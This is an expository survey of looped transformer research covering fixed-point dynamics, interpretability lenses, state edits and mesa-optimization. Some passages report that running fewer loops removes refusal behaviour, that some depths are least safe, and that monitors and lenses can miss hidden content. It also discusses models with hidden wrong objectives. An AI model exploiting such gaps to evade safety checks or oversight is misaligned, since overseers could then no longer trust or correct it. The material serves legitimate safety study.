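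Ten networks had the same design and the same training task and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten reached an accuracy of 1.000, but they fell into four classes:

- In five networks, the wrong fixed point merged with a repelling one and vanished. Kim calls this a fold, and it happens when a real eigenvalue reaches 1.
- In one network, the wrong fixed point remained but stopped attracting nearby states, which then circled around it. This is a Neimark–Sacker transition, in which a complex pair of eigenvalues grows past size 1.
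- In one network, the wrong fixed point survived all the evidence that Kim tried.
- The other three did not have two competing fixed points.

Eight of the ten were already in their final class after 250 training steps, although the loss was still well above its final value. In a separate set of 15 networks, the class again depended strongly on the starting weights and only weakly on how often the number disappeared.

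The class determines how long hard problems take. The map z → z + z² + b, used earlier for states that linger near a vanished trap, also describes a network just past a fold. For small positive b, passing the place where the fixed points used to be takes about π/√b loops, which is 31 when b is 0.01 and 314 when b is 0.0001. More generally, if a problem lies a distance ε past the fold, the number of loops is C/√ε for some constant C. A problem therefore remains unsolved after N loops only if

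ε < C²/N².

If problems are spread evenly near the fold, the share with such a small ε is proportional to 1/N². Doubling the number of loops would then leave a quarter as many problems unsolved.

Kim checked this on 84,000 problems in seven networks with folds. The formula predicts that 1% of all the problems remain unsolved after ten times the number of loops needed for the easiest ones, which are those farthest past the fold. The measured shares were between 0.7% and 1.1%. The formula also implies that a problem still unsolved after N loops will need about N more on average. If every problem had the same chance of being solved at each loop, the expected wait would not depend on how long the model had already run. However, Kim drew the problems evenly, and a collection with more problems close to the fold would have a longer tail.

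The network with the Neimark–Sacker transition did not follow that law. At h = 0.0386, the wrong fixed point lost its stability, and a state that started there began to circle, taking about 42 loops per turn. For h up to about 0.0497, the state was still circling after 250,000 loops, but above that value it escaped.

Damping would make this network worse. Just past the transition, the eigenvalues have a real part of about 0.99, so smaller steps would bring their size back below 1 and make the wrong answer attracting again. Damping can stabilize a fixed point whether its answer is right or wrong. Suppressing an oscillation early could therefore harm accuracy, though nobody has shown that this happened in FPRM.

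Kim's networks are extremely small, with a state of only 16 to 20 numbers, and they process a single input token, so the attention weights are trivial. None of them lost stability through an eigenvalue of −1, although FPRM's slowest modes have eigenvalues close to −1. Kim proposes looking for the 1/N² law in the loop counts of larger looped models, but this has not yet been done.

### Orbits and drifts in Huginn

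Researchers disagree about whether orbiting states are part of a language model's computation. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) ran the Huginn model for 128 loops on a few prompts and plotted the states of individual tokens along their main directions of variation. Many tokens converged, most slowly at key parts of a question. But in a problem that mentions a 3 egg omelette, the state of the token "3" settled into an orbit. Tokens such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the structure of a response, often did the same. The state of the token "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern the paper calls a slider.

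The developers suggest that orbits could serve a purpose like that of the periodic patterns found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic, and that a slider could count loops. The same orbits and sliders appeared from different random initial states, but this consistency doesn't show that they have a function, since a damped pendulum also swings in much the same way from many starts without computing anything. The developers did not disturb an orbit to see whether the answer changed.

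*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) gives a different interpretation, based on a model similar to GPT-2 with three separate loops. As training went on, the updates within a loop became smaller and successive updates came closer to right angles, so the state spiralled around a nearby point. The paper interprets the spiral as fine adjustment and proposes stopping once the difference between successive updates is small. This rule reduced the number of iterations while preserving quality, which suggests that the end of the spiral is unnecessary. The rule does not apply to an orbit that persists. If each update is as long as the last and at right angles to it, their difference is 1.41 times as long as either and never becomes small.

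Huginn can stop looping on a token once the predicted probabilities barely change from one loop to the next, even if its state has not settled. On a conversation benchmark, it scored 5.56 with this rule and 5.63 without it. A state can keep circling while the prediction stays the same, so this rule can end the loops early for a token that would run to the limit under a test of the state.

Blayney and colleagues measured how often orbits and sliders occur across the whole GSM8K test set. The rate depended on the system prompt, the text placed before each question.

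| System prompt | Tokens that did not settle | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long description of a thoughtful assistant | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |

Huginn's developers had used the long description as the prompt for their plots of orbits, so their examples came from the setting where orbits are most common. Padding of the same length had a much smaller effect, so the prompt's content matters as well as its length. In the retrofitted Llama, only 0.08% of the questions had a token that failed to settle, and only when there was no system prompt.

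Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds behind these rates by looking at the trajectories, and they warn against relying on the exact figures. Their method also counts a token as settled if its state points in nearly the same direction for 90% of the loops, so it misses small orbits. But orbits and sliders stayed rare with other thresholds. Even in the question with the strongest orbit, each layer's attention pattern stayed nearly the same from loop to loop.

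Without a system prompt, large orbits occur in fewer than 1% of questions. Even if every one were essential, they could not explain much of Huginn's accuracy on these problems, unless orbits are much more common in the text it generates. Suppressing them, as Park and Rusch did with FPRM's flips, would test whether they help with the few questions where they occur.

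## Reading the intermediate states of a looped model

Looping might make a model easier to inspect, because there are fewer weights to understand and researchers can watch the same block in every loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues point out in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) that predictions are also easier to read partway through. In an ordinary transformer, the logit lens applies the output layer to states unlike those it received in training. In a looped model, every loop ends at the same layer as the final loop, so the model's own output path can read the state directly.

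However, many looped models settle, and a settled state carries little trace of the steps that led to it.

### After the state has settled

To test whether loops are steps of an algorithm, one can skip a loop and see whether the answer changes, or compare what the block does in successive loops. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, prove that both tests are uninformative once the state has reached a fixed point. Since f(z*; x) = z* there, skipping a loop still gives z*. For a given input, the Jacobian depends only on the state, so it is the same in every later loop, as is any map of features or circuits derived from the state. If the state is only close to a fixed point and the loop is a contraction there, the differences between loops are correspondingly small.

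Running sums illustrate the problem. One looped model adds each position's input to the previous position's value, as in the earlier example. Another joins neighbouring partial sums, which doubles the number of inputs each sum covers in every loop, and keeps track of that number. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, their states are as follows.

| Loop | One position at a time | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
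| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

After loop 4, skipping a loop changes nothing in either method, and successive loops look identical, so you can tell the methods apart only from the earlier loops. Measurements at the fixed point are still useful for other purposes, such as checking the answer or measuring how quickly small disturbances die out.

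Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers on two tasks with bit strings: reporting at every position whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and adding one to a binary number. All 64 models had perfect accuracy on strings of the lengths used in training. On longer strings, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 1, and from 0.10 to 0.95 even among models that differed only in their random starting weights.

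The usual tests did not distinguish these models. In the 50 models that solved enough examples to test, skipping one loop never made a correct answer wrong. The Jacobians of successive loops were very similar in every model, and no measure of similarity between loops was clearly related to accuracy on longer strings.

### When each position is finished

Zhang and colleagues instead measure each position's convergence time, the first loop after which its decoded answer no longer changes. In the table, these times are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first method and 1, 1, 2 and 2 for doubling. With 32 inputs, the last position would converge after 32 loops with the first method and five with doubling. How convergence time grows with length therefore helps identify the algorithm.

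They applied this measure to models that multiply a list of permutations and report the product so far at every position. The models worked through the list from left to right, finishing a fixed number of positions per loop. That number depended on how many loops the models had in training. With permutations of four objects, models trained with one loop per position finished one position per loop, and models trained with a quarter as many loops finished four per loop.

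A decoded answer might stop changing for reasons unrelated to the underlying computation, so Zhang and colleagues also altered the state at one position and let the model continue. The error never spread to earlier positions. It spread to later positions that were unfinished, but not to those that had already finished. This is strong evidence that the convergence times follow the computation itself.

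When the value at a finished position was altered, one model restored the correct value within a loop, while three others almost always kept the wrong one. In those three, a wrong value seems as stable as a right one, so their settled states are not evidence that the loops correct errors.

Convergence times also helped predict which models would handle longer lists. In three groups of 16 models, each group differing only in starting weights, the share of positions finished at the training length had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.90 with accuracy on longer inputs. The correlations for path independence were 0.31, −0.66 and 0.21, although Anil and colleagues had found that path-independent networks did better on harder problems. The negative correlation probably arose because models that fail to learn a task can settle early on wrong answers. The similarity of successive states had a correlation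 of −0.77 in the same group, so such measures can sometimes detect failed models.

The speed can vary within one model. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow eight steps through a graph. On some inputs, a model's decoded position advanced mainly one node per loop, and on others mainly two. They then froze the block and trained linear maps that changed the state before one additional loop. One map made the loop advance one node in 99.6% of cases, and another made it advance two in 98.2%. Copying attention weights from one run into another often changed the destination too. The incoming state therefore helps determine what the block does, so we can't predict what a given loop will do from the block's weights alone.

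All of these tasks have a known correct value for each position or step, which ordinary text lacks. Zhang and colleagues studied models with at most 25 million weights and did not test Huginn or Ouro.

### Decoding language models loop by loop

Olszowiec and colleagues made a similar measurement in eight looped language models, recording when the top prediction for each token stopped changing. In six of them, including all four versions of Ouro, the top prediction was already final after the first loop for 76–89% of answer tokens. In Huginn, it was final for only 33% after one loop, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of the 16 loops. The later loops of most of these models are therefore unlikely to show how the model chose a token.

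An early decision can be wrong. For 3–11% of prompt tokens, an earlier loop predicted the correct next token but the last loop did not. A majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop.

If successive loops carried out successive steps of reasoning, intermediate results should become readable before the final answer. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Huginn with small arithmetic problems that the model had to answer without writing out any working. For 2 × 3 + 1, the 6 should appear before the 7. In the 67 questions analysed, all of which Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate and final results rose in the ranking together during the first few loops, with the final result generally ahead. The two swapped places around the sixth loop in most examples, and Lu and colleagues could not explain why.

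The results depended heavily on the tool. They compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which passes the state through Huginn's two final blocks before the output layer. After the fourth block of a loop, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits from the same state. After the first block, the logit lens was the one that gave digits. A lens can therefore miss information that is present in the state, so the failure to find separate steps is only weak evidence that there are none.

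However, Huginn's accuracy suggests the same conclusion. Without writing out its working, it solved only 4.9% of GSM8K problems with 32 loops, and more loops did not help. When it wrote out its working, it solved between 25% and 38%, depending on how strictly the answers were marked.

A successful reading can also mislead. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a looped model with 2.3 million weights on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Classifiers reading the model's state detected their target perfectly at every loop. But classifiers that saw only the input and classifiers trained on the model before it had learned the task did just as well, so the perfect score was not evidence of what the loops had computed.

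Reading the output can also miss differences between states that affect later loops. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) describes looped models whose states drifted in size even though the models were trained to predict well after every loop. The output layer normalizes the state first, so it gives the same prediction for h and 10h. But the next correction changes the direction of 10h less than that of h, so later predictions can differ.

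### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 for ordinary transformers, tries to read a state by its effect on a later one. It averages the Jacobian from a layer v to a target layer t over many texts,

J = average of ∂hₜ/∂hᵥ,

and applies the output layer to Jhᵥ. Unlike the tuned lens, it is not trained to match the model's predictions. The average is useful only where a change in the state has similar effects across texts. If the same change raises a value in half of them and lowers it in the other half, the average effect is zero.

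*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applied the Jacobian lens to Ouro 2.6B (four loops of 48 layers), Huginn (16 loops), and Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. It used a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", which never mentions "Italy". In Qwen, the lens could carry the concept of Italy across 39 layers. In Ouro, the lens could carry the concept within one loop, but not from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3, even though the states at both points contained it.

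Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's later loops, which first convert the state back from its token-predicting form. They trace this conversion to training that scores the prediction after every loop. A lens aimed at the end of each loop avoids the problem. On the riddle, this lens produced words such as "footwear" in loop 1 and "Italy" from loop 2 onwards.

In Huginn, the lens worked over only about two loops, whichever loop it targeted. With a separate lens for each part of the run, a concept that appeared in loop 2 or 3 remained readable through all 16 loops. To test whether the state stored the concept, Wang and Reid removed the input injection from loop 8 onwards. The answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 after one loop and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they instead swapped in another prompt's injected input, the output changed to that prompt's answer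 in all 30 tests, even when the swap came as late as loop 12. The loop therefore keeps recomputing the concept, as we would expect from an attracting fixed point that depends on the input.

A lens fitted to one part of Huginn's run also appears to work elsewhere, which would be an advantage of looping. Lenses aimed at loops 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991. Wang and Reid interpret this as the block doing the same thing in each loop. But Jacobians are also similar when the state has nearly settled, so the result is weak evidence about the first few loops, in which Huginn forms its answer.

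The lens can still help to diagnose errors. When asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Ouro gave the correct answer, the lira. Over its loops, readings of "Italy" became more frequent, while those of "euro" fell after loop 2. Huginn gave the wrong answer, the euro, and "Italy" hardly appeared in the readings of any of its states.

A serious limitation is that the lens can detect only content that affects its target. When Wang and Reid asked the models to keep a concept in mind, that concept was no more readable than unrelated ones in any of the three models. The lens cannot distinguish an absent concept from one the model holds but isn't using, so it can't be used to show that a model has nothing hidden in its state.

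### How long an edit has to last

A stronger test of a reading is to change the state and check whether the answer changes as the reading would predict. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another partway through a question, such as one country with another, and counted how often the model's answer fitted the new concept.

| Model | Where the edit applied | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
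| Qwen | layers 24 to 48 | 42% |
| Ouro | loops 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| Ouro | loop 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro | loop 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro | loop 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn | last three groups of loops | 13% |
| Huginn | last group only | 13% |
| Huginn | second-to-last group only | 3% |

In Ouro, an edit has to continue through every remaining loop to change the answer. When an edit in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by loop 4, while the original returned to first place. Edits in loop 4 alone failed because the original answer was already established by then, and the edit could not displace it. In Huginn, only edits within about the last two loops mattered, and extending them to earlier loops added nothing. Huginn's low scores partly reflect its weakness at the task, since it answered only 44% of the unedited questions correctly.

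Ouro's recovery resembles the feedback that was hard to find in the late layers of ordinary models, but it has limits. When a single concept's direction was removed from loop 2, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct. When Wang and Reid removed the ten directions that best described each state, only six did, although removing ten random directions did little harm. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers inserted a concept into Ouro's state and asked the model to name it. Accuracy improved only when they inserted the concept in the final loop.

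Wang and Reid studied one main version each of Ouro and Huginn, which differ in training, size and use of input injection, so we can't tell from their comparison which difference determines how long an edit lasts. A version of Ouro trained further for reasoning did behave much like the original, though.

### Testing at more than one depth

If the number of loops can vary, a test at one depth may not predict behaviour at another. In one group of Zhang and colleagues' permutation models, average accuracy on lists of 32 was 38% after four loops, 97% after 16 and 78% after 48. Testing only at 16 loops would have missed both the unfinished answers at four loops and the later decline. Results from one depth apply to greater depths only if the state has settled and stays settled, and even then they do not apply to fewer loops.

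Different properties can also change at different rates. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in the two versions of Ouro trained for reasoning, the gap between confidence and accuracy on prompt tokens grew from 0.13–0.14 after the first loop to 0.18–0.21 after the sixth. So a model can keep the same top prediction while its confidence becomes less reliable.

Safety behaviour also depends on depth, the number of loops a model runs. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that Ouro and Huginn can lose much of their safety behaviour when they run fewer loops, even at depths where they keep most of their ordinary ability (*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*). Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that an intermediate depth can be the least safe, so testing only the final depth is not enough (*Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*).

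Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) found in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* that additional loops made this reasoning less informative on some tasks under stress tests, but they found no evidence that looped models are generally harder to monitor than ordinary ones.

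## Whether repeated layers amount to an optimizer with its own goal

A loop that reaches the same answer from many starting points can look as if it were pursuing that answer. Some AI safety researchers worry about a related possibility, that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective its developers did not intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out this concern and introduced the term mesa-optimizer.

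### The concern about learned optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. The definition depends on the system's algorithm rather than its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier for accuracy, but the classifier generally does not optimize anything.

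A trained model that meets the definition of an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer. Its developers chose the base objective, which training uses to select the model. The mesa-objective is the one the model uses in its search. Making the two agree is the inner alignment problem, which arises because training selects mostly on a model's behavior rather than on the objective behind it.

Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things both get perfect scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the second agent would navigate skillfully to the furniture.

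"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) did not consider any system of its time to be a dangerous mesa-optimizer. It also noted that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to say whether a given model is one.

### Computation, memory and simplicity in looped models

Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search to pay off when tasks vary so much that training cannot prepare a good rule for each. They illustrate this with a toy model. Training has P units of optimization to spend. It spends f(x) of them on a network that can do x units of its own on every task, and divides the rest among N kinds of task. Each task then benefits from

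(P − f(x))/N + x

units in total. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best choice of x is N/2. With ten kinds of task, the network's own search supplies 5 of about 1,000 units per task. With 100 kinds, it supplies 50 of 125.

Three of the other conditions Hubinger and colleagues discuss are relevant to looped models, and one of these is simplicity. A search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour. For example, a program that solves any maze may be shorter than a list of all the turns through one long maze. They therefore expect a preference for simple models to favour mesa-optimizers, and they name weight sharing as one source of this preference. Looped models share weights by design, so this argument applies to them directly.

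Computation is less clear-cut. Search takes time, so limits on running time favour ready-made rules. Since looping does not save computation, a looped model has no more time for search than an ordinary model of the same total depth. It gains time only if it runs for longer, as FPRM can. (Hubinger and colleagues add that pressure to be fast has a drawback. If a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, this pressure favours objectives that are easy to compute over ones that match the base objective.)

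Memory matters because a network that can store intermediate results can continue a computation after it has produced an output. Hubinger and colleagues mention recurrent networks as a simple case. A looped transformer carries its state from loop to loop, but it usually starts afresh at the next token, which receives earlier results only through attention, as in an ordinary transformer. A loop that settles also tends to retain little of its history, since the input largely determines where it ends up. The argument from memory is therefore stronger for networks that carry their state from one decision to the next.

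These considerations are theoretical, and the paper deliberately includes no experiments to support them. They give some reason to look for learned search in looped models, but no evidence that such models contain it.

### From a loop to a goal

The step from "this model repeats its layers" to "this model has a goal of its own" needs four claims:

1. The layers iterate, so that later steps work on the result of earlier ones.
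2. The iteration lowers some function.
3. The model represents that function and uses it across many inputs.
4. The function differs from the training objective in cases that matter.

Looped models are designed to iterate, but ordinary transformers do so only in part. Showing that the iteration lowers some function is almost no evidence that the model has a goal if we can choose the function afterwards.

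Suppose a loop f settles at z*. For any state z on the way there, add up the squared distances from z* over all the loops to come:

V(z) = ‖z − z*‖² + ‖f(z) − z*‖² + ‖f(f(z)) − z*‖² + …

One loop later, the first term has dropped out and the others remain, so

V(f(z)) = V(z) − ‖z − z*‖².

V therefore falls at every loop until the state reaches z*. (The sum is finite if the spectral radius at z* is below 1, because the distances then eventually shrink by a steady factor.)

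This works even when the state first moves away from the fixed point. The matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) takes the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0) and then to zero. The distance from zero goes from 1 to 10 to 0, but V goes from 101 to 100 to 0. It also works when the state keeps drifting, since the map z → z + 1 lowers the function −z at every step. It fails only when the state returns to an earlier one, because the function would need to have a lower value there than it had the first time.

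We can't calculate V without already knowing where the loop ends up, so calling the loop a minimizer of V adds no information beyond the fact that it settles. A Sudoku loop stuck on a wrong grid also minimizes such a function, whose lowest point is the wrong grid. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about behaviour, noting that even a bottle cap acts optimally by the standard of behaving exactly like a bottle cap.

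The claim that repeated layers descend a function can be tested if the function is fixed in advance, because the layers could then fail to lower it. The function behind CRATE failed this test because training pulled the layers away from it. The squared error in the regression experiments did much better. Its formula is the same for every prompt, and it correctly predicted that a trained layer would overshoot on larger inputs.

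### The dispute over the word

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", at least on regression problems. In the 2023 follow-up, they explain that they use the term to stress that the procedure came from training rather than from the model's design.

A LessWrong forum post, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, records a dispute over whether the term "mesa-optimizer" fits. The researcher davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The argument for this view is that during one pass, the model searches for the weights of a small regression that give a low loss, and that it learned to do so in training.

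The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens, found it "vacuous" to call such a network an optimizer. Any program maximizes some function if we choose the function to suit it. On this view, the transformers carry out gradient descent on squared error but contain no general procedure that could accept another loss.

Suppose three examples each have the input 1, and their answers are 1, 1 and 4. Squared error is lowest at w = 2, the average of the answers, while the sum of absolute errors is lowest at w = 1, the middle answer. The trained layer moves towards 2. It would need different weights to move towards 1 instead.

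One reply is that this demand has no clear threshold. A circuit might switch between losses depending on the prompt, or after a change to a single weight, and it is hard to say how much of a circuit can change before it counts as a different one. The existing layer is also adaptable in a narrower sense, because each prompt supplies new examples and so a new function of w to minimize. The charge of emptiness therefore goes too far, since squared error is a definite loss from which testable predictions follow. But the loss is only implicit in the form of the update, and the 2019 definition requires an objective that the system explicitly represents.

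Other critics in the discussion objected that the worrying kind of optimizer scores its outputs by their effects on the world, whereas this one scores how well a line fits data. Defenders answered that this requirement would exclude the gradient descent that trains neural networks, which everyone calls optimization. They accepted that the regression procedure does not score outputs by their effects, but thought the result addressed a different doubt, which was whether a learned optimization algorithm is too inefficient or unnatural for training to find.

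The result answers that doubt for small models trained on regression-like tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about large language models. Deutch, Magar and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt at all, score about as high as trained ones on measures of similarity to gradient descent.

Whether or not we call it optimization, fitting a regression to the prompt gives little reason to suspect a conflict with the training objective. In the linear sequences of the 2023 study, the least-squares estimate is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the rule behind the sequence, so it is a good way to predict the next vector, which is what the model is trained to do.

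### A network that plans its moves

The clearest example of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for such games. It applies three layers three times before every move and carries its state from one move to the next. It learns from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or search algorithm.

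In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say a network is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes on the network's state at each square of the board to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto the square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Across the whole board, these predictions form connected routes.

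They then held the player still for five steps at the start of each level, which gave the network 15 extra passes. With each pass, the routes they decoded became better predictions of what the player later did. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle.

Bush and colleagues edited these plans to find out whether the network uses them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's state so that the probes would read the long route. Depending on the layer, the player then walked the long way in 90–99% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 56–81%. Random changes of a similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

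In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured how extra thinking time affects the player's success rate. Six additional steps raised the rate by 4.7%, but it dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. On the levels that the player solved only with the six extra steps, it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

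The trained network also gained time by moving the player in a circle early in many levels, although every step slightly reduced the reward. The decoded plan was usually poor when such a circle began and improved faster than usual during it. Forcing six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that most of them served to delay an irreversible push.

However, Taufeeque and colleagues reported in the same study, with low confidence, that they found no explicit search, meaning a process that generates several plans, scores each one and picks the best. They looked for an estimate of each plan's value and did not find one. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines.

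A later study of the weights changed this picture. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that particular channels of the state each stand for pushing a box, or moving the player, in one direction. The network builds a plan from these channels in four steps:

1. Filters place positive values next to boxes, targets and the player.
2. Other filters extend these values square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
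3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the same filters carry back along the route, so that a dead end disappears.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Interventions support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. Erasing what the route channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining channels. When they strengthened the extending filters by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

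Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The evidence that the network searches is strong, since it compares alternatives and discards bad ones on levels that were not in its training data, but the evidence for an explicit objective is weaker, because the same values serve as both the plan and its score.

Those values also differ from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because they do not record how long a route is. The network normally takes the shorter of two routes because that route joins box and target first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer one. One could call this a slightly wrong objective, or the right objective with a search that stops at the first complete route. Either way, the player still pushes boxes onto targets, so the network is far from skilfully pursuing a different goal.

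### Look-ahead in a chess network

Learned look-ahead does not require repeated layers. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without that search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, each with its own weights. It treats the 64 squares as tokens and chooses a move in a single pass.

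Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, to test whether its choice of first move depends on the third move of the solution, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. They first replaced the state at one square with the state from a slightly altered position. Doing this in layer 10 at the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the state at the most sensitive of the unrelated squares lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

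One attention head also carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

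These results concern a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers alternative sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. The extent of this look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

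A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to the same network and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, since the third move was readable and interfering with it changed the odds of the correct move.

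In some puzzles, the network's earlier layers favored the solution but its later layers did not. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the state in layer 13 to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

A flawed training objective could have caused the same mistakes, because the network is trained to match the results of the external search, not to solve puzzles. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, and it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the solution. The network's estimate of who is winning also favoured the position after the correct move in 97% of the puzzles.

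In these puzzles, the look-ahead and the evaluation both favor one move, but the network plays another, which matters for the claim that a model uses the function it represents. The network's late preference for safe moves resembles the preference for red things in the door example, because it fits most of the training data and fails elsewhere. But it acts as a bias applied to the result of the search, and we have no evidence that the network searches for safety.

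### A wrong solution or a wrong objective

When a network that optimizes gives a bad answer, its search may have failed, or it may have succeeded at optimizing the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues also separate these cases, and don't consider an aligned optimizer misaligned just because it makes mistakes.

The in-context regression models can fail in both ways. In the earlier example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the right answer is 6. A layer that stops after one gradient step of size 0.1 has the right objective but predicts only 3. If the network instead treats the same numbers as a plain sequence, 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, and fits a single factor to predict each number from the one before it, the pairs are 1→2, 2→2, 2→4 and 4→3. The best factor is then 26/25 = 1.04, and the prediction is 3.12. Transformers trained on continuous sequences seemed to do something like this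 when given regression prompts.

| What the layers do | Prediction | Change from one more layer | Prediction after many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended pairs, one step of size 0.1 | 3 | +1.5 | approaches 6 |
| Intended pairs, one step of size 0.4 | 12 | −12 | alternates between 12 and 0 |
| All neighbouring pairs, solved exactly | 3.12 | 0 | stays at 3.12 |

The predictions of 3 and 3.12 are almost equally wrong, but adding layers corrects only one of them. Testing the fixed-point error reveals a problem in the two unfinished runs but not in the finished one, which has converged to the exact minimum of the wrong loss.

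This test is also passed by a spurious fixed point, where the objective may be right but the solution is bad. The Sudoku loops can show this case, but linear regression cannot, because its squared error has no false minimum. A fixed-point error of zero shows only that the state has stopped changing. That can happen when the model has found the correct answer, when its search has settled on a bad solution, or when it has successfully optimized the wrong objective.

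A better way to separate the two failures is to improve only the search. Longer runs and new starting points can fix a failed search, but if the objective is wrong, they only find states that score even better on it. Longer runs corrected most of the failures on Sudoku, so by this test most were search failures. Individual cases can remain ambiguous. One puzzle solver settled on a grid with no conflicts after changing one of the clues. It had the wrong objective if its loop lowered only the number of conflicts, but its search had got stuck if the loop was also meant to lower the number of changed clues.

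A halting head cannot learn to distinguish two objectives that agree on every training example. In the mazes with red doors, every label that fits "reach a door" also fits "reach something red".

Hubinger and colleagues describe another case, in which a weak search hides a wrong objective. Suppose a simple strategy and a complicated one both serve the model's objective, but its developers would accept only the simple one. A model that runs just long enough to find the simple strategy behaves well, but it may stop behaving well if it runs for longer. Good behaviour from a looped model at four loops therefore would not guarantee good behaviour at forty, even if its answers were closer to convergence at forty.

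A hidden wrong objective could look like ordinary overthinking, since performance falls as the number of loops rises in both cases. The difference would show in the model's state. In Ouro, the state keeps drifting and accuracy falls with it, so a loss of stability is the simpler explanation. If the model had a hidden wrong objective, its plans would keep improving by some internal standard while getting worse by the standard used in training. To look for this, researchers would need to read a plan and its score from the state at each loop. They can partly do so for the Sokoban network, but not yet for a looped language model.
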